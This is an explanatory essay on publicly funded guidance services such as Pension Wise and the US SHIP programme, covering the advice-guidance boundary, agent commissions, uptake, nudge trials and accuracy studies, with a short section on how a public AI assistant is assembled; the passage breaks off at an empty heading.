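# Public guidance services and what they teach about AI assistants for citizens

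## What are public guidance services, and why do states run them?

A public guidance service gives people free help with a difficult choice and has nothing to sell them. It sets out the options for someone choosing a pension, a health plan or a treatment, or claiming a benefit. A law or a government sets the service up, and the money comes from taxes, public insurance funds or a compulsory levy on the firms in an industry. Some governments now use AI assistants in the same role, such as GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services.

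The main British service is MoneyHelper, which offers guidance on debt, savings and pensions online, by phone and face to face. It began in June 2021 and, according to its *Making your money and pension choices clearer*, combines three older government-backed services. One of these, Pension Wise, offers free appointments to people aged 50 or over, however small their pension pot. The Money and Pensions Service, the public body behind MoneyHelper, runs these appointments with two associations of Citizens Advice bureaux.

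In the United States, Congress created the State Health Insurance Assistance Program (SHIP) in 1990 to counsel people on Medicare, the federal health insurance for those aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. SHIP has counsellors in every state, and nearly half of them are volunteers, according to *The Role of SHIPs in Helping People with Medicare Navigate Their Coverage* (2025), by the health-policy organisation KFF. Navigators do similar work under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that created public marketplaces for private health insurance, by helping people enrol.

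Germany's Independent Patient Advice Service, the UPD, employs doctors, lawyers, pharmacists and other specialists. They take questions on anything from treatment errors to a health insurer's refusal to pay, according to *What is the Independent Patient Advice Service for Germany (UPD)?*, a page on the federal health portal. Voting guides are a looser example of public guidance. Before elections, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, a website where voters mark whether they agree with a list of political statements and then see which parties' answers are closest to their own.

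### Guidance and regulated advice

The distinction between guidance and advice is clearest in British financial law. According to the Money and Pensions Service's *Advice and guidance*, guidance helps people see and narrow down their options and suggests what they *could* do, while advice recommends what they *should* do. The document also describes how liability differs. A guidance provider is liable for the accuracy of its information, and the client is responsible for the decision. An adviser is also liable for whether the recommendation suits the client.

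The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, has a more technical test. Its *Helping firms provide more support to customers making investment decisions* defines a personal recommendation as one about a particular kind of investment that a firm either presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. Giving investment advice without FCA authorisation is generally an offence. According to the FCA's *Pension Wise recommendation policy*, the bodies that deliver Pension Wise are not authorised firms for that purpose, so their staff can give only guidance.

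The FCA's *Standards for Giving of Pensions Guidance by Designated Guidance Providers* (2015), the original rules for Pension Wise, show what this means in an appointment. The guider asks about the client's savings, debts, tax position, health, dependants and plans for retirement. The guider may then explain the advantages and drawbacks of types of product, such as an annuity, which turns savings into a guaranteed income, or drawdown, which leaves the money invested while the client withdraws from it. The guider should also urge the client to shop around, and may hand over a directory of advisers or providers. The guider may not recommend a product, provider or adviser, "explicitly or implicitly", so mentioning one insurer with particular warmth would probably break the rule. The guider may therefore have most of the facts an adviser would want but still cannot tell the client which option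 to take.

The Money and Pensions Service now sets the standards itself, with the FCA's approval, and the newest version took effect in April 2026. The basic restriction remains. MoneyHelper's *Get in touch* tells users that the service cannot recommend specific products or look at their bank or pension records.

Under the FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review*, commercial firms with the right permission may now give "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for groups of customers with features in common. For example, a firm could tell people who are emptying their pension pots too fast that withdrawing more slowly would make the money last longer. JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support* reports that only authorised firms may do this, so MoneyHelper appears to be excluded. It is slightly odd that a pension company with products to sell can now go further towards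 telling a customer what to do than the free public service can. In *New FCA targeted support*, by the consumer organisation Which?, experts warned that firms might steer customers towards their own products. The FCA replies that its rules already require firms to watch for harm and put it right.

American guidance can go further. SHIP counsellors use Medicare's online comparison tool to go through named plans with their clients, and some SHIP offices help clients enrol. The British standards would not allow that last step, since they forbid guiders to arrange a sale. Neither service is paid by sellers. SHIP counsellors receive nothing from insurers, and Pension Wise providers may accept no incentive beyond their statutory funding.

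### What an agent earns from the client's choice

Most people who choose a financial or insurance product could get help from someone who sells it, but the seller often earns more if the client picks one option over another. Medicare is an unusually well-documented case of this kind of conflicted advice.

People joining Medicare have two main options. Under original Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and the patient owes a share of the bill, with no upper limit. Many people add Medigap, a private policy that covers much of that share, and a separate plan for prescription drugs. Under Medicare Advantage, a private plan provides the person's Medicare coverage. It usually includes drugs, caps the patient's yearly costs and limits the choice of doctors to a network. In 2026 the average person could choose among 39 Medicare Advantage plans. The decision can be hard to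 undo because, after an initial six-month window, insurers in most states can reject Medigap applicants on health grounds, with some exceptions.

Insurance agents help people through all this without charging them, because insurers pay the agents. *The complexity of Medicare enrollment decisions for beneficiaries* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on the programme, calculates what an agent could earn from enrolling a 65-year-old woman in Arlington, Virginia. For 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, capped the first-year commission in most states at $694 for a Medicare Advantage plan and $114 for a stand-alone drug plan. Renewals pay up to half as much. Medigap commissions have no federal cap, so MedPAC assumed the usual 20% of the premium in the first year and 10% afterwards. On a mid-priced policy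 costing $1,860 a year, that is $372 in the first year and $186 a year afterwards.

| Agent's commission | Medicare Advantage | Medigap and drug plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $694 | $486 | $208 |
| Each of the next four years | $347 | $243 | $104 |
| Five years in all | $2,082 | $1,458 | $624 |

If the client keeps the same coverage for five years, the agent earns $624, or 43%, more from the Medicare Advantage plan than from the other route. *Information sources that beneficiaries use to make Medicare enrollment decisions* (Tabor, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), a set of MedPAC staff slides, gives the difference as "about 30%" because it divides the $624 by the larger total.

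The gap depends heavily on the Medigap premium. With MedPAC's percentages, it closes at a premium of $2,900 a year, and above that the agent earns more from Medigap. At the 2023 national average premium of $2,604, the five-year gap would be a little under $180, though that average covers all Medigap policies, while the Virginia example prices one new customer. Commissions also differ between Medigap policies. An agent who sells the same woman a mid-priced Plan G, which has fuller coverage, makes $282 more over five years than one who sells her the cheaper Plan N.

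MedPAC could not count bonuses and administrative payments, which have no set cap. CMS believes administrative payments alone far exceed commissions. MedPAC therefore thinks its example may understate the incentive to favour Medicare Advantage. That seems likely, although some Medigap insurers also pay bonuses.

None of this proves that agents steer people badly. Many clients in MedPAC's focus groups described good experiences with agents who had checked their medicines and doctors against each plan, and most felt that their agent acted in their interest. A few had doubts, and one asked whether agents "get the same amount of money from every company". Agents told MedPAC that they want long relationships with clients and that a difference in commission would not lead them to sell the wrong plan. *Industry associations blast MedPAC view of Medicare agents* (Rupe, 2025) quotes the head of one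 trade body, who said that an earlier MedPAC discussion "disparaged the role of agents and brokers".

Clients can judge whether an agent listened, so their good opinion is real evidence about the service. It is weak evidence about the plans they ended up with, because they have no easy way to judge plans the agent never mentioned. Agents do not have to represent every insurer. The Commonwealth Fund, a health-research foundation, checked three large online agents' tools in five metropolitan areas and found that they listed on average 43% of the Medicare Advantage plans on Medicare's own comparison site. The Department of Justice has alleged, in a complaint against three insurers and three large brokers, that the brokers sent clients to whichever insurer paid the biggest kickbacks.

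Several insurers have also stopped paying commission on certain plans, possibly because those plans were selling too well. Some agents told MedPAC that they then send clients to SHIP or Medicare's helpline, so the public service handles the cases on which nobody earns anything. The CMS caps on pay have not removed the problem, because they narrow the differences between Medicare Advantage plans but leave the difference between Medicare Advantage and Medigap in place. The main argument for public provision is that a counsellor on a public salary, or a volunteer, earns the same whatever the client picks. That argument depends on the service having enough staff and users to make a difference, and SHIP has too few of both.

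A second reason is that the state itself often created the choice. In 2015 the British government gave people with a defined contribution pension (a pot of savings rather than a promised income) far more freedom over how to use it. They could take cash, buy an annuity, draw the money down without limits, or combine these. The government also introduced a "guidance guarantee", which the FCA described as entitling everyone with such a pension to free and impartial guidance, and this led to Pension Wise. Medicare Advantage likewise exists because Congress chose to offer private plans inside a public programme.

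### Arm's-length bodies and capture

A guidance service that earns no commissions can still have conflicting interests, because somebody funds and oversees it. Many governments assign guidance to an arm's-length body, a public organisation that a ministry funds or sponsors but does not run day to day. The Money and Pensions Service, for example, is sponsored by the Department for Work and Pensions and funded by levies on financial firms and pension schemes.

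The *Financial Guidance and Claims Act 2018* requires the body to give "free and impartial" guidance on pensions and to set standards for the people who deliver it, but also gives the responsible minister some control over the body. The minister may issue directions, which the body must follow and the minister must publish. The minister may also issue guidance, which the body must take into account, but the section that grants this power does not require the minister to publish the guidance.

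Capture is a public body's gradual shift away from serving the public. In industry capture, firms with a stake in the body's work cause the shift; in political capture, the government of the day does. For example, a money-guidance service might gradually stop mentioning high charges because the firms that pay its levy complain each time, or a benefits service might drop a payment from its leaflets because ministers want fewer claims. Capture is harder to spot than conflicted advice. MedPAC can look up the size of a commission and calculate totals from it, but a captured service may answer every question accurately and still leave things out.

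### How an AI assistant is put together

An AI assistant can be captured too, and it has more places where that could happen than an office full of counsellors.

An AI assistant is built around a model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The company or institute that trains it is the model supplier. The body that deploys the assistant, for example a government department, is the operator. The operator writes the instructions, a standing text that the software sends to the model along with each user's messages. In them, the operator might tell the model to discuss only pensions, to recommend no products and to pass anyone in distress to a helpline.

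Most public assistants also need retrieval, which means fetching passages from a chosen set of documents and having the model answer from them. If a 58-year-old asks whether she can take some of her pension in cash, the software searches the chosen documents, perhaps the pension pages of a government website, for the passages closest to her question. It then gives the model those passages, the operator's instructions and the question, and the model writes a reply. Retrieval bases the answer on approved, up-to-date material, although the model can still misstate a passage or add something from its training. The choice of documents also matters, because the assistant is unlikely to bring up an option that none of them mentions.

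The third party besides the user is the funder, which may also be the operator. In February 2026 CMS, which runs Medicare, asked companies about commercial AI products that could answer beneficiaries' questions in conversation, handle routine helpline calls, put plan documents into plain English and recommend plans based on a person's claims records. If CMS bought such an assistant, it would be the operator, the developer of the underlying model would be the supplier, and the federal government would be the funder. If MoneyHelper ran one with its present funding, a levy on the financial industry would pay for it, including firms that sell the products its users ask about.

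The last item on the CMS list, recommending plans, goes beyond guidance in the British sense. Choosing a plan for someone based on their medical claims is a personal recommendation, for which a human adviser would need a licence and bear legal liability. CMS has not yet explained in any detail what it plans to buy, or who would be responsible for a bad recommendation.

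## How many people use public guidance, and who misses out?

Most people who take money from a British pension for the first time do so without using Pension Wise. In the year to March 2025, customers accessed 961,575 pension plans for the first time by cashing them in, buying an annuity or moving into drawdown, according to the FCA's *Retirement income market data 2024/25*, which is based on reports from pension firms. They had taken regulated advice on 30.6% of these plans. They had a Pension Wise appointment before accessing just under 11%, or about 103,500 plans, according to Which?'s *Why fewer people are getting pension advice*. For nearly six in ten plans, customers had neither advice nor an appointment.

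That 11% is the nearest thing to a measure of uptake, the share of a service's intended users who use it before they decide, but it is rough. The FCA counts plans, so someone who cashes in four small pots without an appointment counts four times. Its data come only from firms it regulates, which leaves out some workplace schemes. People can also get pensions guidance from MoneyHelper without booking a Pension Wise appointment.

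Surveys count people instead and give a higher figure. In the FCA's 2022 Financial Lives survey, 18% of those who had accessed a defined contribution pension in the previous four years had seen or phoned a Pension Wise specialist, according to MoneyAge's *One in five pension dippers had appointment with Pension Wise, FCA finds*. Another 20% had used the website, and 63% had not used the service or had never heard of it. By the 2024 survey, the 63% had fallen only to 60%, according to Richmond's *Most savers did not seek Pension Wise guidance in last four years*.

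Pension Wise appointments have fallen in recent years while the number of plans has grown. The service held 130,000 phone and face-to-face appointments in 2018/19, up from 87,000 the year before, according to Roach, in *Pension Wise sees more than twofold increase in service interactions*. The Money and Pensions Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2025* (2026) gives 119,000 for 2023/24 and 112,000 for 2024/25. Some of the fall may be people who moved online, because the total leaves out Pension Wise Digital, a self-paced online appointment. The number of plans rose by 61% between 2020/21 and 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Priorities*. Actuarial Post's *£91bn taken from pensions in 2025/26 as annuity sales rise* gives 1,047,008 for 2025/26, 7% above a revised figure for the previous year.

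The Money and Pensions Service beat its 2024/25 target of 105,000 appointments. That target was roughly one appointment for every nine plans.

Regulated advice has not filled the gap. Its share of first-time access to pension pots fell from 33% in 2022/23 to 31% a year later, as Actuarial Post also reported, and has stayed there. *Fewer pension savers using regulated advice before accessing pots* (Jones, 2025) reports a much steeper fall for drawdown, from 66% of plans in 2018/19 to 45% in 2024/25. In the 2025/26 data, more than half of annuity buyers had neither advice nor guidance, according to a specialist at the wealth manager Quilter quoted in *Demand for annuities rises but absence of advice a concern, experts warn* (Brearley, 2026). Quilter sells advice, so it has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but the concern seems fair because an annuity is very hard to undo.

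### Does it matter who skips it?

Not everyone whose plan is in the "neither" column missed out. Nearly half of the plans first accessed in 2025/26 were cashed in completely, and most of those held less than £10,000, according to Lanyon's *Pension withdrawals surge to £91 billion*. Someone emptying a £3,000 pot can still be unpleasantly surprised by the tax, but may not gain much from a 45-minute appointment.

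Drawdown differs because the saver has to keep making decisions for decades. Savers moved 401,137 plans into drawdown in 2025/26. Owners of about half of all drawdown plans were withdrawing more than 8% a year, while the rule of thumb for making a pot last 30 years is about 4%. Some of these people will have other pensions and know what they are doing, but the FCA figures don't distinguish them from people who will run out of money.

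Advice is expensive for a modest pot. Which? gives the average initial charge as 2.4% of the sum invested, with about 0.8% a year afterwards. On a £21,000 pot, that is £504 at the start and then £168 a year. People with mid-sized pots therefore probably have the most to lose from low uptake of guidance, because their pots are large enough to matter but too small to make an adviser look like good value. In the 2024 Financial Lives survey, 75% of people over 45 either had no clear plan for taking their pension or did not realise that they had to choose.

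### SHIP and the Medicare agents

Uptake of SHIP looks even lower. Tabor and colleagues reproduce results from a 2022 Commonwealth Fund survey, which asked people aged 65 and over what sources had guided their choice of coverage. Only 5% of those in original Medicare and 4% of those in Medicare Advantage named SHIP, compared with 30% and 31% who named insurance agents. Among Medicare Advantage members, more people named advertising (7%) than SHIP. The most common answer in both groups was no help, at 45% and 37%.

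These percentages are not strictly comparable with the British ones because they rely on people's memories and count people rather than plans. This hardly matters, though, because the gap is so wide: agents, who have conflicts of interest, reach at least six times as many Medicare beneficiaries as SHIP, which is free.

SHIP would struggle to help many more people. Just over 10,000 counsellors, many of them volunteers, saw nearly 1.2 million people in the second half of 2025, or about 120 each. Those months include the autumn enrolment period, when most of the demand arrives. One SHIP office had to stop taking appointments three weeks into the 2025 period. A SHIP interviewee described that autumn as a "perfect storm", in which insurers closed plans, agents referred more clients and SHIP's own publicity brought in still more. An office that has stopped taking appointments would need more counsellors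 before better advertising could help.

### The passport and the Stronger Nudge

Britain has tried harder than most countries to find out what gets people to use guidance. Early work concentrated on letters. Pension firms used to send customers nearing retirement a "wake-up pack" of 50 to 100 pages, in which any mention of Pension Wise was easy to miss. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to public policy, put the essentials on one side of A4 and called it a Pensions Passport. People who received it were ten times more likely to visit the Pension Wise website than people who got the usual pack. The number of visitors may still have been small, though, and visiting the website is not the same as having an appointment. The FCA has required a one-page summary in every pack since November 2019.

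The more ambitious experiment resulted from the Financial Guidance and Claims Act 2018, which requires pension schemes to refer customers to guidance and explain what it is. While the bill was in Parliament, members of both Houses complained that too few people used Pension Wise, and ministers promised to test different approaches before writing the detailed rules. The Money and Pensions Service commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team to run the test, and *The Stronger Nudge* (Farghly, Milward and colleagues, 2020) reported the results.

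Three pension providers, Aviva, Hargreaves Lansdown and Legal & General, took part in the trial for 19 weeks between October 2019 and February 2020. The researchers randomly assigned the providers' call handlers to one of three groups, and customers who rang about taking money from their pension reached a handler at random. Handlers in the control group mentioned Pension Wise as usual and perhaps gave out its number. Handlers in the online-booking group explained the service and offered to book an appointment during the call. Handlers in the transfer group offered to put the caller through to Pension Wise, where an agent made a similar pitch and took the booking.

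The script presented the appointment as a normal step in accessing the money: "The next step in the process then is to get you booked in". It also mentioned that the service was free and impartial and that earlier customers had liked it.

The providers logged 5,653 callers. The researchers removed 1,518 who said they had received advice or guidance in the past year. The remaining 4,135 had an average age of 62 and a median pot of £21,000. The researchers counted both bookings and attendance over the six weeks after each call, because people might accept an appointment out of politeness and never turn up.

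| | Usual practice | Online booking | Transfer to Pension Wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers | 1,825 | 1,175 | 1,135 |
| Booked an appointment | 3.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Share of bookings kept | 89.5% | 80.9% | 76.7% |
| Attended an appointment | about 3% | about 11% | about 11% |

Both nudges nearly quadrupled attendance, with no significant difference between them. This effect is much larger than is usual in the field. Farghly and colleagues cite a review of 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", in which the average gain was 1.4 percentage points. Some people do seem to have booked out of politeness, since roughly a quarter of the extra bookings led to no appointment, but the other three quarters led to appointments that would not otherwise have happened.

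Nobody could explain why 44% of the callers in the trial ended up in the control group, although the groups were alike in age, sex and pot size. Nearly half of the 4,135 either could not remember whether they had received guidance or were never asked, so the sample probably includes some people who had already been to Pension Wise. If so, the effect on everyone else was probably a little larger than the table shows. The technical appendix also appears to wrongly give the odds of attending as 46% to 50% higher in the nudged groups. Attendance rose from 3% to 11%, which means the odds rose more than fourfold, and the raw regression coefficients fit that figure.

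### Who said no

About 86% of callers did not book, even when someone offered to make the booking for them. The most common reason handlers recorded was that the caller already knew enough, which accounted for 41% of refusals in the online-booking group and 35% in the transfer group. About a quarter did not want to do it then and might look into it alone later. Only 4% to 6% said they wanted their money without waiting, and fewer than 1% could not find a suitable date or place. Handlers logged no reason for many of the rest.

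Interviews with 18 of the savers, a small sample, explain the "knew enough" answer better than the tally does. Two kinds of caller gave it. Some had large pots, owned their homes and had read up for years; one had taken five or six pension courses. Others had small pots and no other investments, lived from day to day and had rung up for a lump sum, convinced they could do nothing else with the money. One of these asked, "Advice for what, what do I need advice for?" The people who accepted mostly fell between these extremes. Some had done their own research and wanted to check it, and others had lost a job or a husband and had only recently begun to think about retirement.

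Two thirds of the trial's callers rang to ask for a particular option, usually one they had already settled on. Callers who rang to explore their options had more than four times the odds of booking, after allowing for age, pot size, region and provider.

So a nudge at the moment of access comes late for many people, including some who know least. It works on people who are still undecided. The researchers found no sign that its effect varied with age, sex or pot size, so it did not measurably favour the better off. But it did nothing to close the gap between people who think they have a choice and those who think they have none.

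### After the nudge became a rule

Since 2022 the nudge has been compulsory, so providers must offer a Pension Wise appointment to customers who want to access or transfer their pension. Attendance should have jumped if the rule had worked as well as the trial, but phone and face-to-face appointments did not jump, and their number fell between 2023/24 and 2024/25. The share of savers in the Financial Lives survey who had not used the service fell by three points between 2022 and 2024.

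A national rule has no control group, so uptake might have been even worse without it. Still, there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect outside the trial. The three providers had volunteered and had paid for their own staff training, which was at best a full day with role play. Many customers now access their pensions online and never speak to a handler. A firm that offers an appointment only because it must can do so in a tone that encourages customers to decline. Even in the trial, where the handlers were willing participants, some found the script awkward and reworded it.

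Roughly 564,000 of the 961,575 plans from 2024/25 had neither regulated advice, which 30.6% had, nor Pension Wise guidance, which 103,500 had. If the nudge raised attendance among the owners of those 564,000 plans by 8 percentage points, as in the trial, there would be about 45,000 more appointments, an increase of two fifths on the current number. About 519,000 plans would still have had neither.

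The calculation depends on several assumptions, and most of them make the nudge look more effective. It counts each plan as a person, although someone with three plans needs only one appointment. It applies a result from people who phoned their provider to people who clicked a button on a website. It also assumes the 2022 rule has had no effect, although the figures may already include some of the 8 points. The subtraction looks sound, because few people seem to have used both Pension Wise and regulated advice. If everyone who used Pension Wise had also taken regulated advice, 69% would have had neither, but Which? puts the share at nearly six in ten.

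### The argument over automatic appointments

The House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee wanted to go further than the nudge, under which a saver who does nothing gets no appointment. It recommended a target of 60% for use of Pension Wise and a trial of automatic guidance appointments, which savers would get unless they opted out.

Just Group, which sells annuities, has pushed the same idea for years. Its communications director, Stephen Lowe, told MoneyAge that the nudge would prove "too timid" and that the government kept refusing even to pilot the alternative. He pointed out that most people know Pension Wise exists and that 88% of its users said it helped them decide what to do. Just Group would presumably sell more annuities if more people heard an impartial account of them, but that does not make its argument wrong.

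Several years of figures show no surge in use, so the argument that the nudge is new and deserves time is weaker than it was when ministers first refused to pilot automatic booking. There are better objections, and the Stronger Nudge trial supports some of them. People whom handlers had persuaded to book were less likely to turn up than people who had booked unprompted, and automatic booking would reach people who are even less willing. Each missed appointment wastes a guider's time. Some callers already saw the offer of an appointment as an obstacle to getting their own money. In 2018 Parliament was also concerned that guidance should engage people and not become a box-ticking exercise, which an appointment nobody asked for could easily be.

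Cost is probably the largest obstacle. The Money and Pensions Service received £23.7 million in levy money for Pension Wise and related work in 2024/25, or about £210 for each appointment attended. Reaching 60% of the plans accessed that year would have taken about 577,000 appointments, and the extra ones would have cost around £100 million at the same rate. The actual cost would be lower because many people own several plans and online appointments should be cheaper. Even half that sum would be a large increase for an organisation whose levies raised £176.5 million for all its work, including debt advice.

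These are reasons to be careful about a national scheme, but much weaker reasons to oppose a trial. A trial would need only a few thousand callers and would measure what is in dispute, such as how many people opt out, how many turn up and whether they resent it. The Stronger Nudge trial was that size, and ministers had promised to test different approaches, so it is hard to see why they should not test this one.

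### People who ask a chatbot instead

Some savers who never book an appointment may be asking a general AI chatbot, but nobody seems to have counted them. Professional Pensions' *One third trust AI tools for pension guidance, says Scottish Widows* (2026) reports a survey by a pension provider in which 30% of people said they trusted AI tools to help with their pension. The survey measured trust rather than use, and it doesn't show whether chatbot users skip Pension Wise or consult both. The official data don't show this either, because they record only regulated advice and Pension Wise, so a saver who used only a chatbot is counted as having had no help. In the United States, the Commonwealth Fund survey came out a month before ChatGPT, so it could not have measured ChatGPT use.

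The refusals in the Stronger Nudge trial suggest whom a chatbot might reach. About a quarter of those who refused meant to look into things later on their own, and a chatbot should suit them because it is available at once and they can take as long as they like. It offers much less to callers with small pension pots who believe a lump sum is their only option, because they wouldn't think to ask about alternatives.

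## Is public guidance accurate, and does it change what people do?

Persuading more people to use public guidance is worth the money only if the guidance is right and makes some difference. Evaluators measure three things that are easy to confuse: satisfaction (whether users liked the service), accuracy (whether its answers were true and complete), and effect (whether users did anything they would not have done otherwise). A service can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a client may like a counsellor who gives the wrong enrolment date, or may get the right date and ignore it.

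### Satisfaction with Pension Wise

The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed Pension Wise users every year from 2016/17 to 2019/20. In the last survey, 94% of people who had completed an appointment were satisfied and 3% were dissatisfied (Hughes, Pinakova and Shah, *Pension Wise service evaluation*, 2020). Among people who used the self-guided version on the website, 82% were satisfied. Satisfaction with appointments was also 94% in Ipsos MORI's *Pension Wise service evaluation* for 2016/17. By 2023, satisfaction was 91% for telephone appointments and 73% online (Money and Pensions Service, *Pension Wise users much more likely to feel well informed*, 2023).

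These are good scores, but they have the same weakness as Medicare clients' praise for their agents. Users can tell whether a guider was patient and clear, but usually not whether the guider left out something important. The 94% also excludes the 14% of people who booked an appointment but missed it or left early.

Ipsos MORI also tested what people knew, which is better evidence. It gave users and non-users eight statements about pension options to mark as true or false, and counted only the answers they were sure of. A month after an appointment, people got 70% right on average. Website users got 64%, and people who had not used Pension Wise got 43%. For example, 76% of appointment customers knew for certain that they did not have to withdraw their whole pot, compared with 42% of non-users.

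Part of that gap probably existed before anyone spoke to a guider, because people who book a pensions appointment have usually already started thinking about pensions. Ipsos MORI weighted the non-users to match the bookers demographically, but 78% of bookers were confident about managing money, compared with 70% of non-users. Hughes and colleagues warn that the non-users are "not meant to be a strict control group".

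Timing causes a similar problem. In the 2023 survey, 70% of telephone customers had worked out how much income they would need in retirement within three months of their appointment, while only 36% of non-users had ever done so. But people tend to book when they are about to take their money, which is when most would do the sum anyway.

The evaluations come closest to measuring Pension Wise's effect by asking customers whether it changed their plans. In both 2019/20 and 2023, 57% of appointment customers said that because of Pension Wise they had changed, or would change, how they took their pension. Pension Wise does not aim to change anyone's choice, so a lower figure would not be a failure. The figure also depends on people's own explanations of why they changed their minds, and nobody knows how many would have done so without an appointment. The Stronger Nudge trial could have measured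 this, but its researchers did not record what callers did with their pension pots.

### Mystery shopping at SHIP

*Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs* (Dugan, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy by mystery shopping, in which people posing as ordinary users asked questions with known answers and their replies were recorded. Between September 2023 and August 2024, shoppers aged 55 and over contacted SHIP sites in 16 states by phone or in person. Some posed as people about to join Medicare, and others as people who also had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

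Reaching a counsellor was often difficult. Of 306 attempts at 131 sites, 122 (39.9%) failed. All 45 visits in person succeeded, but only 139 of the 261 phone attempts did. In the most common type of failure, the shopper left a message and nobody called back. An attempt counted as failed if two tries brought no return call within two business days, which is rather strict for an office that relies on volunteers.

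The 184 completed contacts covered 19 questions, seven to 13 per shopper, and the researchers scored each answer as accurate and complete, accurate but incomplete, not substantive, or incorrect. An accurate and complete answer dealt with every part of the question. On when to enrol, for example, the counsellor had to mention both the period around the client's 65th birthday and the later periods when people can change their coverage. An answer that mentioned only one was scored accurate but incomplete. Answers with no real information, such as telling the shopper to ask the plan, were scored not substantive.

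On average, 40% of answers were accurate and complete, 34% were accurate but incomplete, 18% were not substantive and 7% were incorrect. These shares varied widely between topics.

| Question | Complete | Incomplete | Not substantive | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When can I enrol and change coverage? | 57% | 33% | 7% | 3% |
| How do original Medicare and Medicare Advantage differ? | 6% | 89% | 6% | 0% |
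| What should I consider about Medigap? | 3% | 89% | 7% | 1% |
| Is this doctor in this plan's network? | 26% | 0% | 65% | 9% |
| What is this plan's yearly cap on my costs? | 47% | 11% | 28% | 14% |
| What should I consider about special plans for people with Medicaid? | 1% | 74% | 24% | 1% |
| Who pays for long-term care if I have Medicaid? | 10% | 59% | 9% | 21% |

In the study, 94.3% of counsellors said something accurate about the difference between original Medicare and Medicare Advantage, but only five of 88 gave a complete answer. About a third did not mention that Medicare Advantage limits the choice of doctors, which is one of the main reasons to avoid it.

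Counsellors did worst when asked whether a particular doctor was in a plan's network, which only 26.1% answered accurately. Most of the others told the shopper to contact the plan or said nothing useful. Dugan and colleagues point out that "contact the plan" may be the more helpful reply in practice, because plans' directories of doctors are often wrong. Of the 31 counsellors who gave a definite answer, eight got it wrong.

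Incorrect answers were rare overall but could be expensive for the client. A fifth of counsellors wrongly told shoppers with Medicaid that Medicare would pay for long-term care, or that Medicaid would not. Ten of 88 told shoppers with employer insurance that they had to join Medicare or would be enrolled automatically. An incomplete answer can do as much harm as an incorrect one if the missing part would have changed the client's decision. Two thirds of counsellors gave the right premium for a plan, but only 19% added that the client would also have to pay the ordinary Medicare premium. The shoppers recorded answers in set categories and may have missed small errors, so the true error rate is probably higher.

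Some private insurers offer special plans for people who have both Medicare and Medicaid. When shoppers asked what their options were, only 43 of 96 counsellors (44.8%) mentioned these plans. When shoppers asked directly whether any were available nearby, 66 answered correctly. So at least 23 counsellors could answer a question about the plans but had not brought them up, and clients who have never heard of the plans would not know to ask. In some places counsellors may have a good reason not to mention them, since a SHIP worker in another study said that most local providers did not take part in the special plans on offer.

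Shoppers who visited in person got complete answers 52% of the time, compared with 36% by phone. Visits also lasted longer, averaging 49 minutes for shoppers without Medicaid, compared with 31 minutes by phone. The visits took place at only a few of the sites, so those offices may have been better than the rest.

Counsellors who earn no commission can still be biased. One told a shopper that Medigap policies were "expensive and complicated" and that she did not recommend them, though the researchers did not measure bias systematically.

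### A letter that changed decisions

The best-known evidence that free information can change decisions comes from an experiment in *Comparison Friction* (2012), by Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues. They recruited patients of the University of Wisconsin's hospitals who had stand-alone Medicare drug plans. In late 2006 the researchers asked each person which medicines they took, entered the list into Medicare's comparison website, and randomly divided people into two groups. One group received a printout of all the available plans and a letter showing what their current plan would probably cost them the next year, which plan would be cheapest for their medicines, how much they would save by switching, and the deadline. The other group received a letter with the address of the website, where they could have found the same information for free.

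Of the people who got the personal letter, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the others. On average, including people who did not switch, the letter cut predicted costs by about $100 a year, or 5%. Kling and colleagues call the gap between the information people could have and the information they use "comparison friction."

The saving is a prediction based on the medicines people took in 2006. A 2008 follow-up estimated that actual costs were $137 lower in the letter group, but with a standard error of $217, so the true saving could have been zero. Letter recipients also missed most of the possible savings. They could have saved an average of about $530 by moving to the cheapest plan, but only 9% did, and 72% kept their existing plan. Nearly half of the 406 participants had a college degree, far more than among older Americans generally, but the letter worked at least as well for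 those without one.

This kind of friction still exists. After the 2024 enrolment period, 53% of 439 drug-plan members said they had not compared plans, according to *Medicare Part D Beneficiaries' Self-reported Barriers to Switching Plans*.

The Wisconsin letter went beyond guidance in the British sense, because it effectively recommended a plan. Later research suggests that the recommendation was probably important. Hodson and Bruine de Bruin (2025), in *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans*, describe a randomised trial of an online tool for choosing a drug plan. Of the people who used the tool with expert advice, 37% switched plans, compared with 29% of those who used the tool alone and 28% of those who had no help. Only 1,185 of the more than 29,000 people invited joined the trial, so even these figures come from unusually willing people.

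Even a specific recommendation often fails to change what people do. Hodson and Bruine de Bruin also describe a project in which pharmacy students gave about 1,300 free consultations on drug plans. Roughly seven in ten clients were paying more than they needed to, and almost half of those clients declined help to switch.

In two California trials, the effect of emails depended on the decision people faced. *Health Plan Switching and Health Care Utilization* (Lovchikova, Feher and Lian, 2024) tested emails to households that already had insurance and qualified for a plan covering 94% of their medical costs. The emails raised the rate of switching to such plans by 75% in relative terms, but many households still did not switch. *Effect of Personalized Outreach on Medicaid to Marketplace Coverage Transitions* found that emails to households losing Medicaid had no effect on whether they enrolled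 in new insurance, but a personal phone call plus an email raised enrolment by 6.9 percentage points from 14.5%. Changing to a better plan is a fairly small step, while people losing Medicaid have to apply for new insurance and may have to start paying for it.

### Free guidance with little or no effect

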